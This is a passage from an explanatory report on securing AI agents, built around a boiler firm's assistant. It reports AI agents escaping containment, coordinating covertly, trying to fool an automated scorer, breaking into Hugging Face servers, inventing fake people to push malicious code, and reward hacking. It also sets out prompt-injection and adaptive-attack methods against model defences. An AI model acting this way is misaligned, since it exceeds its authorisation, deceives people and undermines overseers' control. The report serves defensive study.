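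Google launched its AI Vulnerability Reward Program in October 2025. The announcement, *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025), directs "content-based safety concerns" to the feedback tools inside each product. Those tools record details such as the model version and the user's context, which Google's safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and retrain the model.

Press accounts of the programme differ on prompt injection. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* listed prompt injections as out of scope, along with jailbreaks and alignment issues. heise's *Google* report said that prompt injections qualify if the victim can't see them and they change the victim's account. Two Google employees, Kotheimer and Di Bartolo, later wrote in an abstract for the DEF CON 34 security conference, *Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program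 (AI VRP)*, that the scope included "sensitive data exfiltration and rogue actions impacting user security caused by indirect prompt injection". These accounts are consistent if Google rewards injections that leak data or cause a harmful action, but not those that only change what the model writes.

Google also bases its bug bounty payments on an attack's effect. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* describes the most serious category as attacks that "modify the state of the victim's account or data" with a clear effect on security. SecurityWeek reports that Google pays up to $20,000 for these attacks in flagship products, which include Gemini and the main Workspace applications, and up to $15,000 for leaks of sensitive data.

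Google has since added a bounty closer to OpenClaw's test. In December 2025, eWeek's *Google Offers $20K Bounty for Chrome AI Security Breach* reported that Google was offering up to $20,000 for breaching the new protections around Chrome's AI agents. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* confirms that the separate Chrome programme now has reward categories for AI features.

### Three reports about the boiler firm's assistant

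Each programme covers its own organisation's products. To compare them, suppose the boiler firm had built the same assistant on OpenClaw, an OpenAI agent or Google Workspace. A researcher uses test accounts, with an invented customer in place of Mrs Adeyemi, and reports three problems.

In the first, a hidden line in an email makes the assistant end its reply with a rude limerick. In the second, the line makes it send the customer's address to a stranger, as in the original attack. In the third, text in a calendar entry makes it run a command that escapes its sandbox and changes files elsewhere on the machine.

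| Report | OpenClaw | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rude limerick in a reply | Closed, because nothing was bypassed | Out of scope without demonstrable harm | Content issue, for in-product feedback |
| Leaked customer record | Closed, unless the attack got past a rule the firm had set | In scope if it works at least half the time | In scope as data exfiltration |
| Sandbox bypass | Valid | Probably moved to the Security Bug Bounty | Probably in scope; the reward depends on the effect |

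All three programmes would reject a report about the limerick. If the added text were instead a false bank account number for paying the firm, OpenAI might accept the report under its category for other harmful actions. If the assistant also saved the number and inserted it in later replies, the report might fit Google's category for lasting manipulation of a victim's AI environment. OpenClaw's maintainers would still want to know what the attack had bypassed.

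The programmes differ most over the leaked record. OpenClaw's maintainers would close the report if the assistant had permission to look up any customer and write to any address. If the firm had configured a rule that customer details could go only to the address on file, and the attack got past it, the same leak would be a valid report of a policy bypass. The classification depends on the firm's configuration, even though the customer's loss is the same in both cases.

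Part of the difference probably comes from who runs the product. OpenAI and Google operate their agents and can change them for every user at once. OpenClaw's maintainers publish software that other people configure, and they can't know whether a particular assistant should be able to email a particular address.

OpenAI's programme might not accept the leak that the boiler firm discovered in October either. The firm knows that one email worked. If the same text worked in only one of ten repeat tests, the report would fail the 50% requirement, even though a real customer's address had already reached a stranger.

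The third report is valid for OpenClaw even though it began with a planted instruction, because the sandbox failed. OpenAI handles problems that let users exceed their authorised permissions under its older Security Bug Bounty, and its staff can move reports between the two programmes. Google's categories, as listed by SecurityWeek, mostly describe effects, such as altered data or unauthorised use of server features, so the researcher should show what the escape made possible. An escape that exposed nothing valuable might earn less from Google, but it would still be a broken boundary under OpenClaw's rule. That rule can catch a weak sandbox that a test based on harm might miss because nobody has yet found a damaging use for it.

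### What an exclusion tells an auditor

A bounty's scope defines which reports an organisation will pay for or act on. A problem can be out of scope for reasons unrelated to its danger. Google's earlier table of AI bugs (2023) excluded issues the company already knew about, which may be real, and harmful uses of an AI product that were already possible with other tools. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its public programme but runs private bounty campaigns for some of them, including attempts to get biological-risk content from ChatGPT Agent.

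OpenClaw excludes reports about gateways exposed to the public internet and about uses that its documentation advises against. The maintainers have already warned operators about these uses, so another report wouldn't help, but an operator who ignored the warning still has an exposed gateway.

Companies also assess the same danger outside their bug bounties. Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) describes a search of the public web for planted instructions, prompted by the security community's expectation that indirect injection would become a main way of attacking agents. Google looked for these instructions whether or not they had yet caused harm that would earn a reward.

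Scope can change because of workload alone, even when the flaws it excludes are as dangerous as before. On 1 October 2026 Google stopped accepting product vulnerability reports in its open-source programme, citing a rise in automated submissions, most of them invalid. TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* quotes the company as directing researchers to its other programmes, so the pause doesn't close the AI one.

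## Distrusting the host machine as well

OpenClaw's maintainers trust anyone who can edit the gateway's configuration files. If the gateway runs on a computer in the boiler firm's office, those people are the staff, but on a rented cloud server they could also include an employee of the cloud company or an intruder in its systems. Whoever controls the host can also switch off the checks in CaMeL and Agent libOS. Some designs therefore try to make an agent's security depend on only part of the machine.

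### Confidential computing and attestation

Cloud companies usually rent out virtual machines, which behave like separate computers but share a physical server. A program called the hypervisor divides the server among them, and it can normally read all their memory. Confidential computing uses processor features to prevent the hypervisor from reading that memory.

The boiler firm would still need to know that the cloud company had turned these features on and loaded the right software. Attestation provides evidence of this from a distance. Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, use it in a system for agents called Omega. If the firm's assistant ran on Omega, the check would work like this:

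1. Protected memory: the processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory, so the hypervisor sees only scrambled data. A confidential GPU, the chip that runs the language model, also keeps the host out.
2. Measurement: the hardware computes a hash of the first program before starting it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program. Measurements of the software that loads next extend the chain.
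3. Challenge: the firm's computer sends a random number, so nobody can answer with an old report.
4. Signed report: a security processor signs a report containing the first measurement, the random number, a hash of the GPU's own report and a hash of a new public key.
5. Remote check: the firm verifies the signature and compares all the measurements with those of the software it expects.
6. Encrypted channel: the firm uses the public key to agree on a secret key with Omega, and only then sends customer data.

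After each task, Omega returns a shorter report that links the input, the policy and the result to the stored measurements of the agent and model, so the whole procedure doesn't have to be repeated. The firm still has to know which measurements to expect, and if it copies them from the cloud company, it is trusting that company again.

### Omega's trusted base and cost

A confidential virtual machine takes about 18 seconds to start, so giving each agent its own would be slow. Omega puts many agents in one machine and separates them using privilege levels built into AMD's processors. A small monitor runs at the highest level. An orchestrator runs below it, checks every tool call and every message between agents against a policy, and keeps tamper-evident logs. The agents and the model run at the lowest level, where they can't access the checks or each other's memory.

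The trusted base consists of the confidential-computing hardware and Omega's own runtime. The attacker may control the hypervisor, the host operating system, the network and the storage. Agents, models, prompts and tools are untrusted until Omega has measured them. After that, Bodea and colleagues assume that each component behaves as measured, and they don't defend against someone compromising it later. They also exclude physical attacks, side channels and denial of service.

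In tests on web tasks, Omega was on average 7% slower than ordinary virtual machines and 36% slower than containers, a lighter form of isolation. The paper's claim to match non-confidential deployments fits the comparison with virtual machines better than the one with containers. These figures exclude the time spent on measurement. Attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds and the agent 1.6 seconds, although Omega can reuse most of that work. Each request's input and output added about 0.2 seconds.

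The prototype did not yet include the privilege-level isolation, and it ran without the measured boot. Bodea and colleagues estimate that switching between levels would add at most 0.03% to the running time. Since the isolation was missing from the prototype, the tests can't show whether it holds.

They also checked the attestation protocol with Tamarin, a program that looks for flaws in security protocols. The attacker in this model can read, change or drop any network message. The proof shows that if the user's check succeeds, a genuine copy of Omega computed the result and the attacker learned neither the request nor the answer. It assumes that the hardware's own attestation works and that Omega has a secure connection to the registry from which it loads agents. The proof does not cover whether the agent acted sensibly.

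### A genuine agent can still obey a planted instruction

With attestation, the boiler firm could verify that its server is running the right assistant with the right model. But the stranger's white text would still arrive as ordinary data, and the assistant could follow the instructions in it.

Bodea and colleagues also list model attestation as their defence against a backdoor from a model provider. Attestation would detect a swapped model, but not a trigger that was already in the weights when the provider published them.

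Omega therefore relies on its policy to stop planted instructions. In five attack scenarios, the model GPT OSS 120B made the harmful tool call about 98% of the time without a policy, and no attack succeeded with one. Bodea and colleagues wrote a policy for each scenario, so the results show that Omega can enforce suitable rules but don't show that an operator would think of them. In one scenario, the defence was to ask the user for confirmation. The attacks still disrupted work when the policy was on. The model made the correct tool call for 99% of prompts in normal conditions, 71.2% under attack and 81% under attack with the policy on.

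One rule printed in the paper is meant to stop an agent from buying a second guitar, but it counts calls to "but_item" when the tool is named "buy_item". If an operator copied the rule as printed, the policy would pass attestation but never block the second purchase.

### Signed calls with checks at both ends

Even on a genuine machine, the application code may be hostile. Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Authenticated Workflows*, respond by placing independent checks on both sides of each call. They assume an attacker with five capabilities:

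- A1, application control: the attacker may control the application's code.
- A2, content injection: they can plant text in data, prompts or the agent's context.
- A3, component compromise: they may take over components and steal their private keys.
- A4, network attacks: they can intercept, replay or change messages.
- A5, compositional attacks: they can combine steps that each look permitted but together break the policy.

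The defence rests on three assumptions:

- L1, cryptographic hardness: nobody can forge a signature without the private key.
- L2, trusted control plane: the services that hold identities, policies and logs, and that route calls, are secure.
- L3, enforcement integrity: the checking code runs correctly, and the application can't bypass it or alter its memory.

Suppose the boiler firm's assistant books a visit. The assistant and the calendar tool each have a private key, and a registry holds the matching public keys. The assistant's side signs the call:

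signature = Sign(K, arguments ‖ policy)

Here K is the assistant's private key, and ‖ means that the software joins the two items before signing them. A checker at the calendar's end verifies the signature, confirms which policy applies and combines the rules from both sides:

P_effective = P_caller ∩ P_resource

The booking goes ahead only if both sets of rules allow it. The calendar tool then signs its result, and the assistant's side verifies the signature before accepting the result. An intruder on the network can't change the date unnoticed, and a compromised assistant can't waive the calendar's rules. However, a missing policy adds no restrictions, so if the calendar company has written no rules, only the firm's rules limit the booking.

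Rajagopalan and Rao argue that, under L1 to L3, an attacker with all five capabilities can't gain unauthorised access without detection. "Unauthorised" means forbidden by the policy, so someone who steals the assistant's key can still do whatever the policy lets the assistant do. The proofs are short written arguments, with no machine check like the one for Omega's protocol.

L3 also means that Rajagopalan and Rao trust the machine but not the application running on it. They compare tampering with the agent framework's program files to compromising an operating system kernel, and exclude both. A hostile cloud operator could do either. The checker at the other end would still limit the damage if it ran on a different machine. Rajagopalan and Rao describe confidential computing as complementary. Running the checkers inside protected memory would make L3 easier to believe.

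The defence stopped every attack in 174 test cases, with no false alarms. Rajagopalan, who works for MACAW Security, and Rao designed both the defence and the tests. They state that "Breaking the system requires breaking cryptography, not crafting clever prompts". But by their own classification, policy rules stop ten of the eleven attack patterns, including prompt injection, so a clever prompt that stays within the policy doesn't have to break any cryptography. The checks take under a millisecond for a local tool call, unless the operator adds a language model as a further judge.

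### AgentKernel and the operating system

In *AgentKernel*, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) distrust inputs, tools and skills but rely on the host's operating system to contain them. Before each tool call, AgentKernel works out which files and network addresses the call may use. It then loads this list into the Linux kernel through eBPF, which runs small checking programs inside the kernel. Any program the tool starts inherits the same limits, and AgentKernel pauses any that breaks them.

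This would help against the weather skill from the Agent-BOM tests, because the Linux kernel would detect its attempt to open a file outside the list.

An attacker who controls the Linux kernel could remove the eBPF checks, so Zou and colleagues put that attack out of scope. AgentKernel can keep an agent's identity key in a hardware enclave, a protected area of the processor, which makes the key harder to steal from a compromised host but doesn't protect the checks. AgentKernel also trusts a remote registry that issues identities, and anyone who stole the registry's signing key could forge an identity for any agent. Zou and colleagues don't claim that the trusted base is small, and they leave machine-checked proofs for later work.

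| Component or attack | Bodea and colleagues | Rajagopalan and Rao | Zou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host operating system | Untrusted | Trusted where the checks run | Kernel trusted |
| Agent's application code | Untrusted until measured | Untrusted | Untrusted |
| Supporting service | Omega's runtime trusted | Control plane trusted | Identity registry trusted |
| Physical attacks | Excluded | Not listed | Excluded |

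### Attacks on the hardware

Omega removes the host from the trusted base by relying more on the processor, and researchers have repeatedly broken the protections it depends on. In October 2025, a team from Purdue University and Georgia Tech published an attack called TEE.fail. SecurityWeek reports that the team placed a device between a server's processor and its memory and extracted secret keys, including some that sign attestation reports. An attacker with those keys could run AI workloads without the protections the customer expects. In the boiler firm's case, the remote check in step 5 could succeed even if the protection in step 1 were missing.

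In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD said it planned no mitigations because physical attacks are outside the scope of its technology. Intel takes the same position, and Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) reports that Nvidia also excludes physical attacks. SecurityWeek reports that Intel urged customers to protect their machines physically after a similar attack, Battering RAM, which software and firmware updates can't fix.

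That advice is hard for cloud customers to follow because the operator they want to distrust owns the building that houses the server. They still have to trust the operator's staff not to physically tamper with the server, and its guards to stop anyone else who tries.

Some attacks don't require physical access to the server. *TDXRay* (2026) describes a side channel that lets a malicious operator's software learn about a protected machine from that machine's effects on shared hardware. Intel's threat model excludes such channels. AMD's reply, also titled *TDXRay*, says AMD's threat model excludes them too and recommends that developers write code whose timing doesn't depend on secret data. AMD's *SNPeek*, a reply to another study of side channels, points to extra protections in the company's newer Zen 5 processors. Omega was designed to defend against a malicious cloud operator, but its guarantees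 hold only if the operator doesn't use side channels.

Other attacks fall within the chipmakers' stated scope. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* describes Fabricked, which lets a malicious cloud host read protected memory and forge attestation reports without physical access. Fabricked exploits motherboard firmware that AMD's threat model treats as untrusted. *BreakFAST* (2026) describes an attack that turns AMD's security processor into a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler.

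Chip makers can fix some of these flaws, though not always quickly. AMD told SecurityWeek that server patches for StackWarp, a flaw disclosed in January 2026, had been available since July 2025. For two newer attacks, Mior and Skyfall, The Hacker News (2026) reports that AMD dated its first fixes 12 August 2026 but planned to give server makers the platform firmware only in November and December. A customer's remote check should therefore reject outdated firmware as well as altered software. AMD also sometimes fixes problems it considers out of scope. For example, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* provides mitigations for an attack that requires physical access.

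### Which deployments justify the cost

The boiler firm probably doesn't need confidential computing. A stranger's email is a more likely threat than a dishonest cloud engineer, and the firm can restrict who receives customer details without special hardware. Its model also runs on another company's servers, so any customer record in the context would leave the protected machine anyway. To protect those records there too, the firm would have to use a model service that offers confidential computing or run a model itself on a confidential GPU.

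The case is stronger when the people operating the server would gain from reading the data, or when the law requires the customer to keep them out. Bodea and colleagues give the example of a compliance agent that handles sensitive employee records and relies on a model and tools from other companies. A business that hosts agents for competing clients has a similar need. For either, a 7% slowdown could be worth accepting if the operator also writes a good policy and keeps the firmware up to date.

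Signed calls suit a wider group because they add little overhead and help whenever an agent and its tools belong to different companies that might later dispute who ordered what. AgentKernel's approach best suits someone who controls their own machine but installs skills written by strangers. An organisation that expects an attacker to gain physical access to the server would do better to keep it on its own guarded premises than to rely on the processor's protections on someone else's.

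## Can security rest on the model's behaviour?

Policies, monitors and protected memory all take work, and the boiler firm could do without most of them if its model reliably behaved well. The model would have to ignore planted instructions and also stay within its authority when nobody is attacking.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences against planted instructions or jailbreaks. The developers of most of these defences had reported that attacks almost never worked. But developers typically test their defences with fixed collections of known attacks, or with general search methods that use little compute and aren't adapted to the defence.

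The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence. Three of their four methods were automated. These generated several texts, scored how close each came to working, and used the best to write the next batch. One used gradients, another trained a language model to write better attacks, and a third made small changes to promising texts. The fourth method was an online competition with more than 500 people. For each defence, the researchers chose the method they expected to work best.

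| Type of defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Marks off trusted text, repeats the user's request or adds a tuned instruction | Over 95% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching; 98% against RPO |
| Training | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% against MetaSecAlign; 100% against Circuit Breakers; every case tested against StruQ |
| Filtering | A separate model looks for attacks | Over 90% against Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor; 71% against PIGuard |
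| Hidden checks | Tests the input in a way the attacker isn't supposed to know about | 76% against MELON, or 95% if the attacker knew its design; every case tested against Data Sentinel |

With fixed attacks, the success rate had been as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign.

On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human competitors together succeeded in all of them. This compares one program with hundreds of people, so it doesn't show that a typical person would beat the program.

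The success rates don't show which defence is best, because each defence had its own tests. The attackers also had a lot of computing power and often received detailed feedback, such as a filter's confidence score. The stranger who writes to the boiler firm gets at most a reply, although he could practise on his own copy of the assistant. None of the twelve defences treats the model as untrusted, so the study isn't evidence against CaMeL.

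Nasr and colleagues conclude, as Anderson did about tiger teams, that a failed attack can't show that a defence is secure.

### What newer models resist

Models have become much harder to hijack since then. The figures below come from tests by the security firm Gray Swan that gave the attacker 15 attempts. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, reproduces the first four from Anthropic's account of its Opus 5 model. The rest come from Gray Swan's later Frontier Hazard Tracker, as reported in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

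| Model | Developer | Attacker succeeded within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 2.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 2.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 64.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Nvidia | 94.3% |

The tracker places Anthropic's models, which by then included Claude Opus 5.5, close behind Google's. The two sets of tests may not use the same attacks, so small differences between their results mean little. But a firm choosing a model for an assistant that reads strangers' emails should take the difference between 2% and 94% into account.

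Developers' own figures depend heavily on which safeguards are active. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Opus 4.8 as a browser agent succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without Anthropic's added safeguards and 0.5% with them. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 across 129 scenarios with Anthropic's protections active. That result applies to Anthropic's own software, so the boiler firm couldn't assume the same protection if it ran Opus 5 inside OpenClaw.

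A model's resistance to attack also depends on the setting. An earlier model, Opus 4.6, withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. But VentureBeat reports that when the model operated a computer through the graphical interface, an attacker with 200 attempts succeeded 57.1% of the time, even with safeguards on.

OpenAI reports indirect injection separately from direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the model's instructions. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives success rates for GPT-5.6 Sol of about 0.05% for direct attacks and 3.77% for indirect ones. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports OpenAI's figures for the newer GPT-6 Sol, which work out at success rates of 0.01% and 2.87%. The boiler firm should look at the indirect rates, because its attackers plant their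 instructions in emails. OpenAI also claims a large improvement against jailbreaks for GPT-6 Astra, but that doesn't show how well the model resists planted instructions.

An attack success rate of zero can also mean the test has become too easy. OpenAI reports in *GPT-Red* (2026) that its latest models had already saturated the commonly used robustness tests, so it trained another model to find new attacks.

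A recent test of Claude Code shows how far such a score can mislead. Claude Code's Auto Mode replaces requests for the user's approval with an automatic safety check. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test commissioned by Anthropic in which 72 scenarios, run ten times each, produced no successful attacks. Johann Rehberger then designed an attack specifically for Auto Mode, and it succeeded roughly 60–80% of the time on a small sample.

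### From one attempt to many

An attacker who fails once can usually try again. The earlier calculation for fifty emails works for any number *n* of independent attempts with success rate *p*:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At 1% per attempt, 100 attempts give 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on that 2025 model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. From the first figure, the formula predicts 38% for ten attempts, which is roughly right, and 99% for 100, which is far too high.

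One explanation is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose 63% of them are breakable and the rest never fail. To get 4.7% overall, each attempt on a breakable scenario must succeed 0.047 ÷ 0.63 of the time, or about 7.5%. The chance of success within ten attempts is then

0.63 × (1 − 0.925¹⁰) ≈ 34%,

which is very close to the reported 33.6%. After 100 attempts, the attacker has broken nearly all the breakable scenarios and gains almost nothing by continuing. This doesn't prove that the scenarios really divide so neatly, but it shows how an average can mislead. Under this explanation, a firm with a breakable set-up faces near-certain failure against a persistent attacker, while a firm with the other kind is safe from these attacks. Neither faces a 63% risk.

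Attempts can also fail together because they use the same trick. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a comparison of two automated attack tools. One found 7,132 working attacks on a small model and the other 4,282. The researchers then retrained the model on each collection and tested it with three unfamiliar attacks. In the worst case, attacks succeeded on 19 of 40 tasks against the version trained on the larger collection and on 11 against the other version. The researchers suspect that many of the 7,132 attacks were rewordings of a few techniques.

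Both effects make the true risk lower than the formula predicts. An attacker who learns from failure raises the risk, because later attempts are better than earlier ones. The same researchers developed a training method that cut the success rate of off-the-shelf attacks to under 0.5%. Attackers who revised their text over about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks, which the researchers had chosen because they were known weak spots.

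No attack succeeded in the 720 runs of the Auto Mode test. If those runs were independent, we could be 95% confident that the true success rate was below about 0.4%. But that limit applies only to attacks like the ones in the test, and Rehberger used a different kind. Repeating the original attacks more times would not have revealed the weakness.

An auditor should therefore ask for an adaptive attacker's success rate after many attempts, measured with the same safeguards the firm will use. The single-attempt rate is a poor substitute, and so is a cut-off such as OpenAI's 50% threshold for bounty reports.

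### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

Even a model that ignored every planted instruction could do harm while pursuing the task its operator set. In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from one another, but many of them communicated, got online and broke into Hugging Face.

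*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Two METR staff members carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research.

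No outside attacker was directing the agents. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they were looking for ways to cheat. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that OpenAI says no model has ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions online, but METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside the scope of their task, but they took part anyway.

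The conditions were unusual. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity to measure what the models could do. It had also trained the research model to be highly persistent. During that training, the model had sometimes earned rewards for getting around the limits of its environment, and it came to do so more often.

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level access to one group of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its own customers' data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't connect the intrusion to its own agents until 20 July.

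METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 long transcripts. Those agents made mistakes, and the investigators took a while to notice some of them. OpenAI also set the period the investigation covered, which left out earlier incidents in training and the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. The scale and outcome are well supported, but the account of why the agents under investigation acted as they did is less certain.

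### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar behaviour later that month. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of seven models in two simulated networks. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

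Nine of the ten runs therefore used Mythos 5, or about one in five of the 43 runs that used the model. That rate shouldn't be applied to other settings, because most of the actions came from one sustained effort by one agent, and later agents reused accounts and files it had left behind.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to persuade the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of harm, but said only human vigilance had prevented a worse result in several cases.

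AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access and turned off the developers' cyber filters, whereas OpenAI's agents had escaped. OpenAI notes that the instructions identified which networks the agents could attack but didn't explain how they could use the internet. Some instructions also wrongly suggested that the task had no permitted solution. This can't be the whole explanation, because agents in other runs had what they needed and still went out of scope. According to AISI's technical paper, quoted by Willison, it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people.

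Anthropic has reported four incidents of its own, in which that uncertainty is greater. It says Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. A search of Anthropic's records found no other cases as serious.

An office assistant is unlikely to attack a software company, but it could cheat at its work. If the boiler firm judged its assistant by the number of unanswered emails, the assistant might mark some as answered without replying. Developers call this reward hacking, and Gray Swan's tracker measures it separately from prompt injection. iAfrica reports reward hacking rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's two Gemini 4 models had the best prompt injection results, so a developer that does well on one problem has not necessarily dealt with the other.

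### Two readings of the July incidents

On one reading, the Hugging Face incident was a failure of complete mediation that OpenAI can repair. The system didn't check every route to the internet, and the agents reached it through a service that supplied software packages. Dubach writes, "An allowed dependency became an Internet path." The shared service also didn't keep the agents' activity separate.

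In late May, an internal team at OpenAI also noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. A security tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. Stopping the test in June would have required no new technology. OpenAI has since removed the package service from that environment and tightened its network controls. AISI's case fits this reading even better, because nothing was checking how the agents used the internet.

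The other reading is that containment itself weakens as models improve. A reference monitor and the services around it are ordinary software. If they contain undiscovered flaws, their strength depends on how good the contained program is at finding them. OpenAI's agents found several previously unknown flaws. The company repaired the service on 5 and 6 July, but by 8 July agents had found a new way to communicate, and soon afterwards they found a new route to the internet. Agents that share discoveries can also combine weaknesses that a reviewer might consider harmless individually.

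The repair lasted only two days, which is the best evidence for this second reading. But OpenAI had repaired a service it could have removed, so the episode doesn't show how long a thorough repair would last. OpenAI also now uses its own models to look for weaknesses in its infrastructure, and if it finds and fixes them before agents exploit them, containment could keep pace with them.

OpenAI's most reassuring figure comes from a test it created after the incident. The model's tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when it had the software and instructions that ChatGPT users get. Much of that improvement may come from the model following better instructions, which changes its behaviour but doesn't strengthen any barrier. A hundredfold reduction might also offer less protection than it suggests when so many agents are involved. If it had cut the 700 participating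 agents to seven, one of them could still have found a way in, though they would have had far less help from each other.

### Evidence that would separate them

It helps to split the risk into two factors:

P(breach) = P(the agent tries) × P(it succeeds, if it tries).

Better training and clearer instructions reduce the first factor, and complete mediation reduces the second. The claim that containment weakens means that the second factor rises as models improve, even after engineers have closed the known routes.

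Most of the available evidence concerns whether a model will try to exceed its authorisation. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security company Socket, reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, compared with 0% for the newer GPT-6 Astra. Socket adds that independent evaluators still saw Astra attempt simulated attacks on software projects and create fake identities. OpenAI similarly cautions in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Even a true rate of 0% would not show what would happen if Astra did try.

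A laboratory could measure the second factor by repairing an environment, freezing it, and instructing older and newer models to escape, each with the same tools, time and computing budget. If complete mediation is enough, newer models should do no better than older ones, and almost none should get out. If containment weakens, escapes should become more frequent or faster with each generation. The laboratory should also record whether each escape used an unchecked route or defeated an existing check, because only the second is clear evidence that better models are overcoming good containment.

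The share of agents from each model in July can't replace this experiment, because we don't know how many agents of each kind OpenAI ran and so can't work out which model was more likely to take part. Although the research model dominated the attack and was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, we can't conclude that training for persistence mattered more than general ability.

The boiler firm can limit what its assistant can reach without waiting for the answer. AISI concluded that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries". If repairs are enough, a check on every outgoing email would protect Mrs Adeyemi's address as long as the firm's rule is right. If better models can eventually defeat such checks, the firm also has to keep records the assistant doesn't need, such as her key-safe code, on a system the assistant can't connect to.

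## Can tools, skills and the agent's own software be trusted?

A check on every outgoing email protects Mrs Adeyemi's address only if the checking software works and nothing else the boiler firm installs can send mail unchecked. The firm wrote almost none of this software. If its assistant runs on OpenClaw, volunteers maintain the harness, another company runs the calendar tool, and strangers publish the skills.

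Threat models differ on whether to trust tools, skills and the agent's own software. For example, OpenClaw's maintainers trust installed plugins, while Li and colleagues treat skills as possible sources of attack.

A skill that can read every file and contact any server is part of the trusted base, even if the auditor doesn't list it as trusted. MITRE (2026), a non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems, found that third-party skills in OpenClaw ran with the agent's full privileges and could write directly to its long-term memory. A firm that installs such skills also has to trust the people who published them.

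### How many skills have flaws

About 26% of agent skills contain at least one vulnerability, according to Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*. In December 2025 they collected 42,447 skills from two marketplaces that required no security review. They kept 31,132 after removing duplicates, very short files, skills not in English and skills whose source had disappeared. Their detection method, SkillScan, worked in three steps:

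1. A scanner searched each skill's instructions and scripts for risky patterns, such as a command that downloads a program and runs it. A separate set of filters looked for signs such as invisible text.
2. A finding from either made the skill a candidate. There were 12,847 candidates.
3. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, read each candidate in full and gave a verdict. It confirmed 8,126.

To measure the error rate, two researchers labelled 200 other skills by hand without seeing SkillScan's results. They found vulnerabilities in 63. SkillScan caught 52 of these (82.5%), missed 11 and wrongly flagged eight of the 137 sound skills (5.8%). Correcting the headline figure for both kinds of error gives

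(0.261 − 0.058) ÷ (0.825 − 0.058) ≈ 0.265.

The misses and false alarms nearly cancel out, so the total is more reliable than any single verdict. In the hand-labelled sample, more than one flag in eight was wrong. Liu, Wang and colleagues give a range of 23–30% for the true share, partly because the model sometimes changed its verdict when they ran it again or reworded the prompt. They also couldn't examine 7,353 deleted skills, some of which may have been malicious.

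### Careless flaws and malicious skills

In this study, "vulnerability" covers malware, insecure code and anything that could become dangerous. Half of the flagged skills had only low-severity problems.

| Highest severity found | Share of all skills | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|
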